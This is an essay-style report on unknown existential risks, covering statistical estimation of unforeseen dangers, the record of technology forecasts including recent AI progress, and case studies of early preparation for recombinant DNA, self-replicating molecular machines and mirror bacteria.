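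*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes one way the highest risk estimates could end up too high. Suppose danger A has a true probability of 0.25% and danger B has one of 1%. If an evaluator puts A at 2%, eight times too high, and B at 1.1%, which is nearly right, A ranks first because of the error. Anyone who ranks many uncertain estimates will tend to find overestimates at the top, an effect known as the *optimizer's curse*.

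To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated an evaluator ranking 100 dangers, most of them tiny and a few much larger. About two-thirds of the evaluator's guesses fell within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the typical run, the evaluator overestimated the danger it ranked highest by a factor of about 60,000. If something similar happened to Ord's list, Dickens's trend could be an illusion, because the least understood dangers are also the newest.

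The factor of 60,000 deserves little weight. The simulation's spread of true risks had to be chosen without any data on human extinctions, and titotal says the result could be orders of magnitude too high or too low. The simulated evaluator also accepts every guess as it stands, whereas a careful one would first move the shakier guesses towards a typical value. Ord, moreover, didn't get his 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers by picking the top of a ranking. Still, the direction of the bias seems right, and it weakens the trend more than Dickens allows. Dickens replies that today's technology is unprecedented and that the United States and the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war more than once. Those near misses are good evidence about nuclear war, but little evidence about whether later dangers will be worse.

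Wiblin applies Schubert's point about broad headings to Ord's table. The table already covers computers through AI, the life sciences through pandemics and physics through nuclear weapons, so Wiblin questions how much is left. A recent example partly supports him. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards *mirror bacteria*, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They thought such bacteria could escape both predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Few people had considered this danger before, but it falls easily under "engineered biology".

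If most surprises fall under the broad headings, a forecaster who has allowed for surprises under each heading should assign less risk to the catch-all category to avoid counting the same danger twice, but the total risk doesn't fall.

Dickens finds one objection compelling, that AI matters more than any unknown technology could. A superintelligent AI might take control of the future away from humanity, while a friendly one might remove most other risks. This makes unknown dangers less important relative to AI, but not small, as the list with 50% for AI and 3% for unknown risks illustrates. The two risks are also hard to separate. If AI speeds up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, it may lead to the unknown technologies, and a resulting disaster could then count as either kind of risk.

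The last objection is that protection will have improved by the time the new technologies arrive. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the total risk for the century at about 1 in 6, but thinks it would be about 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. Dickens answers that better protection may come only because people start working on it now. Ord's own evidence from 2024 is mixed, since governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointingly weak even after Covid.

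### Counting what has turned up only once

Statisticians have a method for estimating how often something new will appear. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), it goes back to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Biologists use such estimates to judge how many more genomes they need to sequence. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, then has to estimate the chance that the next ball has a colour that hasn't come up yet.

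The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose an inspector has records of 40 accidents at chemical plants, and 10 of them are of a type that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next accident will be of a new type is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 40 accidents in turn and looking for its type among the other 39. The ten one-off accidents have no match, so in a quarter of cases, someone who knew only the other 39 would have met something new.

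Even under ideal conditions, any estimate of this risk is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. With 40 accidents, that is a typical error of about 12 percentage points.

Predicting further ahead is harder. An extension called the Good-Toulmin estimate predicts how many new types will appear in a further sample. It multiplies the number of types seen once by *t*, the number seen twice by *t*², the number seen three times by *t*³ and so on, where *t* is the size of the new sample relative to the old. It then adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third and continues alternating. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate can become unstable when *t* is above 1. Suppose the inspector's other 30 accidents consist of five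 types seen twice and four types seen five times. For the next 40 accidents, the estimate is 10 − 5 + 4 = 9 new types, which is plausible. For the next 80, it is (2 × 10) − (4 × 5) + (32 × 4) = 128 new types, which is more than the number of accidents.

The method works badly for existential catastrophes. There have been none, so the inspector would have to divide by zero. Using a list of possible dangers instead doesn't help, because each danger is listed only once. A list of ten dangers gives an estimate of 10 ÷ 10, or 100%, and any other such list also gives 100%.

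The method also assumes independent draws from an urn whose contents stay the same. That is roughly true of asteroids, but new technology adds new kinds of accident to the urn. No number of industrial accidents recorded by 1930 could have revealed the chance of a nuclear one. The estimate also measures only how often new types occur, not how bad they are. It might still be useful within a single industry, where a persistently high share of one-off accidents would suggest that engineers haven't yet seen most of what can go wrong.

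### When the calculation itself is wrong

Unknown dangers can also hide inside the estimate for a known one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives only the probability of a disaster *if its argument is sound*. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

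P(X|A) is the figure in the report. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose the report calculates a risk of one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and in that case the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a lower reported figure would barely reduce it. If the reported figure were one in a trillion, the risk would still be about one in a million.

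The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. A statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. A calculation error led to the loss of a spacecraft on its way to orbit Mars in 1999, because two pieces of software used different units. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because the theory of his time did not include heat from radioactive decay, which was still unknown.

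Kelvin's mistake is the closest to an unknown unknown. A colleague could have checked every line of the arithmetic without finding it.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. A 1999 analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out. The

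 analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was lower, below one in a trillion per year.

That outcome shows how much depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure.

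Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but a calculated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. An estimate as high as 1 in 30 does have room to fall, so the formula gives no grounds for raising it. The formula does count against forecasts of exactly zero, which Grilo found in about 3% of the tournament's answers on extinction.

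Independent arguments can reduce the danger of a hidden flaw. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The second term in the example then drops from one in a million to one in a billion. A 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes took this approach. It argued that such black holes would decay at once, that any stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both points were wrong, the existence of long-lived stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Real arguments usually share some physics, so they are rarely entirely independent. Ord and colleagues also suggest setting up a second team to argue that the danger is real.

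## How far ahead can dangerous technologies be seen?

Knowing where to look for unknown dangers requires forecasting the technologies themselves, because a probability alone doesn't identify where the dangers might come from. People have made such forecasts for well over a century, and a few researchers have gone back to check them.

In 1937 the US National Resources Committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a survey of coming inventions and their social effects. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the work, which ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. Physicists discovered fission a year after the survey came out, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

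Forecasters of that period also did poorly on inventions they could imagine. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Forecasts that nothing would change were about as accurate as forecasts of change. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

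### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that each expert independently rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

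About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication passed, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggests that by 1967 these technologies had been getting cheaper and more capable for long enough that forecasters could extend the trend. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts. The four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The mining forecast was wrong about how people would use nuclear explosives, which already existed in 1967.

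Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations would arrive by 2000. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between one to five and five to one. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. Muehlhauser adds that without forecasts by other experts of the time, nobody can say whether 45% was a good score for such a list.

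### Weapons for the year 2020

Military forecasters appear to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a US Army project and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a split similar to the one Albright found.

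The test was fairly generous, though. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, a working system had passed its trials, gone on sale or entered even experimental use anywhere in the world. A weapon that appeared in 2005 scored as well as one that appeared in 2019. Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which tested whether events happened close to their predicted dates. The date could be off by up to 30% of the forecast's length, so a prediction made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead passed, compared with 38–39% of shorter-range ones.

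| Forecasts | Years ahead | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 33 | Eight judges rated it good, on average | About 45% |
| Military forecasts, 1990s | 20–30 | A working system existed by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues' long-range group | 11 or more | The event happened near the predicted date | 14% |

These collections cover different technologies, so the test can't explain the whole difference. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to score and left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their result is encouraging for an army deciding what to buy, but it is weaker evidence about the technologies that could cause a global catastrophe.

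### The recent record on AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

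Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers. That was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

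Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. So a steady trend helps forecasters, as Albright suggested, but they may not recognise a change of trend until it is well under way.

Forecasts for a single year did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, where the actual result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, so an organisation using it to prepare for cyberattacks would have underestimated those skills.

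Todd's ranking of the forecasters is based on one period of unusually fast progress, so it favors those who expected the most progress. It still makes the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk from AI, 0.38% by 2100, somewhat less reassuring, although rapid progress does not necessarily mean greater danger.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, which kept radiologists busy. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans. By Hinton's count, regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so the technology did arrive, though later than he expected and without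 replacing radiologists.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to cause no large change in employment or GDP over Todd's period, but it is not very hard to predict that the economy will carry on much as before for 18 months.

### Looking for what forecasters miss

All these scores leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Suppose 100 important weapons appear over 30 years, and a forecaster predicts ten, nine of which arrive. The forecaster is right 90% of the time but has missed 91 weapons. Kott and Perconti did not try to count such misses, and they consider this perhaps a more serious limitation than any problem with the scoring. An unknown unknown is always a miss of this kind, so even a perfect score on a list of forecasts would provide little information about it.

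Horizon scanning is an attempt to miss fewer emerging issues. Bill Sutherland, a conservation scientist, took it up after President Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006. Conservationists had not discussed how growing the fuel might affect the environment, and the harms became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, say that their field was unprepared but could probably have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking. Sutherland and other researchers ran their first scan in 2009 and have repeated it every year since.

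A chapter in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) describes the procedure. About 25 experts spend several months searching papers, reports, websites and conferences for early signs of change. Each anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important. Everyone scores the full list, and the organisers keep roughly twice as many issues as they need.

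Each expert then researches roughly five issues that someone else proposed, usually outside their own field, because outsiders may have fewer preconceptions. The group meets to discuss every shortlisted issue without knowing who suggested it. Afterwards, members privately score the issues again, and the top 15 go into a published article.

Private scoring makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the group. The organisers also rank issues by median score, so one enthusiast cannot push a favourite to the top. People still drift towards well-known topics, so the organisers can ask everyone whether they have already heard of an issue. Sutherland and Ockendon report that the whole exercise costs less than £9,000 in most years, but that they have struggled to find people who understand the wide range of new technologies well.

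After ten years, Sutherland and colleagues checked how the 15 issues from 2009 had developed. *Ten Years On* reports that five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. The team based these judgements on a short review of each topic, how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it, and another round of expert scoring.

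The scan identified issues that many conservation organisations did not yet know about. Of the organisations the researchers questioned in 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. By 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had increased.

Eleven of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects, which is a good result for a list meant to be speculative. However, the review didn't cover important issues that the scan had missed, and the chapter in Beard and Hobson calls for research on them. Researchers could start with the candidates the panel voted down, though they would still overlook anything that nobody submitted. The review also could not establish whether the scan had caused anyone to act.

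A scan for future dangers can only pick up signs that already exist, so a good one might have revealed the risk of nuclear winter in the 1960s but not that of the atomic bomb in 1930.

### From warning to decision

Some governments employ permanent staff to scan for signs of future change. Singapore began planning for the future in its defence ministry in the late 1980s and set up its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 to look for blind spots, according to the centre's *Who We Are*. *Futures Thinking in the Singapore Government* (Johari and Wee, 2024) reports that the centre is part of the Prime Minister's Office and had about ten staff in 2024. The staff watch for small or local changes that could spread, use scenarios to test current policies, and train other civil servants to do the same.

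*Strategic foresight*, which Kwek and Parkash wrote while they ran the centre, describes its work on Covid-19. After the pandemic began, the staff studied how it might change the world over the next two to five years and wrote briefs on particular policy questions. They made the briefs look like ordinary policy papers to make them easier for officials to use. Kwek and Parkash believe the work led to richer discussion and sounder policy, but concede that it is hard to point to a single decision that resulted from it.

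This is thin evidence that the centre's warnings change decisions. The judgement comes from the people who ran the centre, and their main example is a response to a disaster already in progress. The centre may still have had plenty of influence, because officials who absorb an idea over several years rarely record where they got it. Singapore isn't unusual. A report published by the UK Government on foresight in several countries found only limited evidence of its impact, even though governments have practised it for decades.

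An Australian case is much easier to trace. Since 2006 the Australian government has used a system that searches news, research and social media for signs of animal and plant disease. According to the chapter in Beard and Hobson, the system found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Other businesses closed by the disease were also selling their equipment abroad. Australia responded by requiring all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

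This warning named a specific route of infection, reached an agency responsible for stopping it, and suggested an affordable remedy. Biologists also already knew the virus. A warning about an unfamiliar technology would probably have none of these advantages.

Failing to see a danger is a different problem from seeing it and not acting. Conservationists did not see the harm from biofuels in time, and a scan might have helped. Officials had listed pandemics as a danger for years and would have learned little from another scan, yet Ord still found spending on defences disappointing after Covid.

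Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, explain why governments often fail to act on extreme risks. Each risk is unlikely and may be decades away, while politicians work to much shorter timetables. A country that prepares pays now, but the benefits go to the whole world and to later generations, so every government is tempted to wait for another to pay.

Officials may also have a reasonable excuse, since civil servants generally want solid evidence before they recommend a policy, and a scan looks for issues that don't have much evidence yet. Four of the 15 issues from 2009 had come to little or nothing ten years later, and nobody could have been sure in 2009 which four. It would make sense to respond to such a list with cheap steps at first, such as paying someone to investigate each issue and deciding what finding would justify doing more.

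### What people can foresee

Whether a technology is possible seems easiest to foresee, provided the underlying science exists. Most of the military forecasts were right about this much, and forecasts of information technology did well in both reviews.

A technology's form is probably harder to foresee than what it will do, though none of these studies scored form separately. One of Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts was cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". They were confident about what the technology would do but left open how it would work. Knowing what a technology will do may often be enough to prepare for it. For example, a city that expects cheap flying weapons can plan shelters without knowing what will power the weapons.

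Dates are much harder to predict, as the 14% success rate and the 2054 forecast for mathematics both suggest. Planners can partly make up for this by preparing early, or by tying each step to a laboratory event instead of a particular year.

The effects of a new technology are also very hard to foresee, and a mistake about them does more damage to a plan than a mistake about when the technology will arrive. A government that gets the date wrong may still build the right defences, though too late, but if it gets the effects wrong it may build the wrong ones. Scientists foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone built one, but they worked out nuclear winter only decades afterwards.

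## What came of early preparation for self-replicating and intelligent machines?

Scientists and writers have several times prepared for a dangerous technology because of a forecast, sometimes decades before anyone could build it. Four of these efforts left enough of a record to compare. Three concerned things that copy themselves, namely bacteria carrying foreign genes, molecular machines, and mirror bacteria, and the fourth concerned intelligent machines.

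| Technology | Prominent early warning | Its state at the time | Its state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | About a year old | Routine |
| Self-copying molecular machines | 1986 | Not built | Not built |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | Not built | Not built |
| Intelligent machines | 1965 | Not built | In wide use and improving quickly |

Somebody described each of these dangers before anyone prepared for it, so none was an unknown unknown. But some of the descriptions were wrong, and the cases therefore show how well preparation works when people have misjudged a technology's form, timing or effects.

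### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1973 biologists showed that they could put such DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA every time it divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people and give them cancer, so Berg put the experiment off.

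In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and no violation came to light.

The scientists replaced the pause with rules at a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. Eugene Russo, looking back 25 years later, describes those present as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants wanted every experiment to have both physical and biological containment. The laboratory provided physical containment, and ranged from an ordinary bench to a sealed room with filtered air. For biological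 containment, scientists were to use strains of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that any they spilled should die before reaching anyone. They were also to carry the foreign genes on pieces of DNA that could not easily move into other bacteria.

The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger both barriers had to be. The participants thought a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous germs, should not be done with the facilities of the time. They knew their estimates of risk were guesses, so Berg and colleagues recommended strict standards at first, which scientists could change as they learned more, and accepted that many of the hazards might turn out smaller than they feared.

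The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines on this model in 1976. Biologists then tested the fear. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice caught the virus far less readily from the bacteria than from the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years and continued to do so.

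Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in the half-century since. That alone could mean either that the rules worked or that the danger was never large. But if strict containment had been preventing serious harm, accidents should have become more common as the rules loosened. They did not, so the fear of 1974 seems to have been mostly mistaken. Biologists could only have learned that by doing experiments, and the rules let them do so while limiting the harm if the fear had been right.

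Scientists paused their experiments for months, then spent several years taking expensive precautions with experiments that proved harmless. They seem to have found this bearable. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that later used the NIH guidelines as a model, notes that privately funded laboratories voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review. But the Institute was looking for an encouraging precedent, and *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the meeting's wider meaning controversial.

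A common criticism of Asilomar is that scientists settled a public question among themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, seemed to agree in 1976, when it halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents with no training in the field then studied the research and let it continue with a few extra precautions. Their conclusion was so close to the scientists' that wider participation at Asilomar might not have changed the rules much, though it might have reduced distrust of the scientists.

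The neglect of misuse looks more serious. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was building up a secret programme that later applied genetic engineering to weapons. Weakened bacteria protect well against a scientist's carelessness, but they don't stop a scientist who wants a strong strain. Biologists knew this in 1975, but it was not until 2004 that the Fink report, an influential American study, set out which kinds of experiment would most help someone make a weapon. Wain-Hobson writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the categories the US government now refuses to fund appeared in that report.

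### Molecular machines

Berg's colleagues could test whether their fear was justified because they already had the technique, but K. Eric Drexler had nothing to test. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one such machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas quotes a warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this outcome "grey goo".

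Freitas was among the first to put numbers on the scenario in which machines convert living matter into copies of themselves. Such machines give off heat, and the faster they work, the hotter the planet gets. Freitas calculated that machines slow enough to add only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to finish, and faster ones would be easier to notice. The doubling arithmetic was therefore right but left out a physical limit, which would leave some time for a response.

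The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, drew up guidelines at a workshop in 1999 and published a revised version in 2000. Their central principle was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggested making a machine depend on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. It could also receive its building instructions by radio instead of carrying them. If it had to carry them, its makers could encrypt them so that a single copying error would turn the whole blueprint into nonsense, which would prevent the machines from evolving.

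The participants decided against endorsing a treaty. They argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. The argument has some force for a technology that promises great wealth, because obeying the ban means giving up a lot, so someone will be tempted to cheat. It is much weaker when few people want the technology.

Self-replicating machines did not arrive, but public alarm about them grew, especially after computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about self-replicating technology in *Wired* in April 2000. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, and their 2004 report found no evidence that such machines were possible in the foreseeable future. The report was more concerned with very small particles, which were already on sale and can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance.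 It recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took a similar view of runaway self-replicating machines, known as "grey goo", but said that more radical forms of nanotechnology could still benefit society.

In the same year Drexler dropped the central scenario. He and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe exponential manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes an alternative in which small special-purpose tools would sit inside a factory, like robots along a conveyor belt, and make parts that other tools joined into larger ones. The factory as a whole might produce another factory, but any machine taken out of it would be inert. A free-living replicator would be harder to design and less efficient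 because it would also have to find its own energy and raw materials.

This moved the danger from the machines to their products, such as large numbers of cheap conventional weapons. Jacobstein still thought determined terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, build a replicator able to spread in nature. But nobody would build one by accident while trying to make something useful, and most of the guidelines from 2000 guarded against accidents.

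### The price of a false alarm

Preparing for molecular machines took very little direct work. A dozen or so people met for a weekend, and some of them revised a document over the next several years. If that had been all, the effort would be easy to defend even if it was unlikely to prove useful.

The other harms are harder to measure. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious questions such as competition between states. Jacobstein pointed out that existing safety laws covered particles but did not account for how their properties change at very small sizes. These very small particles were in shops and factories at the time newspapers were writing about grey goo. In 2006 the Royal Society was still urging the government to involve independent scientists more in its follow-up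 to the 2004 report.

Fear may also have damaged the research. The Foresight Institute says that Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the leading scientific spokesman for the US nanotechnology programme, rejected Drexler's machines because Joy's article threatened the programme's funding. The institute was not neutral, and Smalley also gave chemical reasons, such as that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too thick and sticky to place single atoms. The programme spent billions of dollars without funding Drexler's approach. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, reported that none of the money had gone even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006. It is therefore hard to say how much of Drexler's forecast was wrong and how much was never tested.

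Some of the safety thinking would have been useful in biology. In 2015 two groups of biologists built *E. coli* that could not survive without an amino acid that does not occur in nature, which is the same safeguard as the artificial vitamin. They seem to have reached the idea through biology rather than the Foresight guidelines. The rules about encrypted blueprints and radio instructions, by contrast, still apply to nobody. General principles seem to last longer than design details when the technology takes an unexpected form.

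### Mirror life

Drexler's idea of tough bacteria that outcompete real ones became a serious worry again in 2024, when biologists warned about mirror bacteria. Many molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and life mostly uses only one. For example, its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

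*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The 38 signatories included people who had worked towards creating mirror cells. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that the warning came at least a decade before anyone could build one.

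Living things recognise each other by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit bacterial molecules, and enzymes cut the bacteria into pieces that the body uses to direct its defences. Many of these receptors and enzymes would not fit mirror molecules. Outside the body, viruses that normally kill bacteria could not use a mirror cell's machinery to multiply, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

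A mirror bacterium would also have trouble eating. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that someone could engineer the cell to use others. Its spread would depend on growth minus losses. Suppose an ordinary bacterium doubles every day but predators and viruses kill half the population in that time, so its numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that doubled only every ten days but had almost no losses would grow about a billionfold in 300 days, if its food lasted.

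The argument combines well-established facts, but its conclusion remains a prediction about something nobody has observed. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity while hindering some of the ways bacteria infect cells. A bacterium that cannot attach to cells may still do harm if it enters through a wound and multiplies in the blood. The obvious way to find out how often that would happen is to create mirror bacteria, which everybody wants to avoid. Researchers can still test isolated mirror molecules against immune cells, which seems the best way to narrow the uncertainty.

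An article in Think Global Health estimates the time available at 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard, and quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, as thinking mirror life is "probably quite some ways off". If AI accelerates research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, these estimates may be too high, though much of the work needs slow experiments.

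Preparation for mirror cells has moved quickly for such a distant danger. Scientists discussed the danger in 2025 and 2026 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, among other places, and at a conference in Singapore in September 2026. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) distinguishes mirror molecules from self-sufficient mirror cells and lists open questions, including how to detect mirror material. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could spread past natural barriers, with possibly catastrophic results.

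The United States Government (2026) took the most concrete step so far in July 2026, when it published a policy that bars federal funding for the riskiest life sciences research. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that the ban explicitly covers creating mirror organisms. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). However, it does not cover private laboratories, and the administration would need Congress to regulate them. As of September 2026, no government had outlawed the creation of mirror life, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

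Some proposals go further and would have companies that sell DNA and other biochemical components check for orders that could help someone build a mirror cell. They would also limit the help AI systems can give. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which aims to prevent it worldwide, recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to succeed. The July policy works somewhat against this, since it also bars federal funds for researchers in China. Governments can discuss a shared limit without funding each other's researchers, but it is harder to build trust between scientists who may not work together.

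Almost everyone thinks building a mirror bacterium is a very bad idea, the synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025, as quoted by BBC Science Focus. The signatories do not believe that anyone is now trying to build one. Scientists disagree about how early research toward one should stop. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. If only the finished organism were banned, researchers could still build the ribosome. Banning the ribosome as well would mean giving up useful medicines to guard against a cell that may be decades away.

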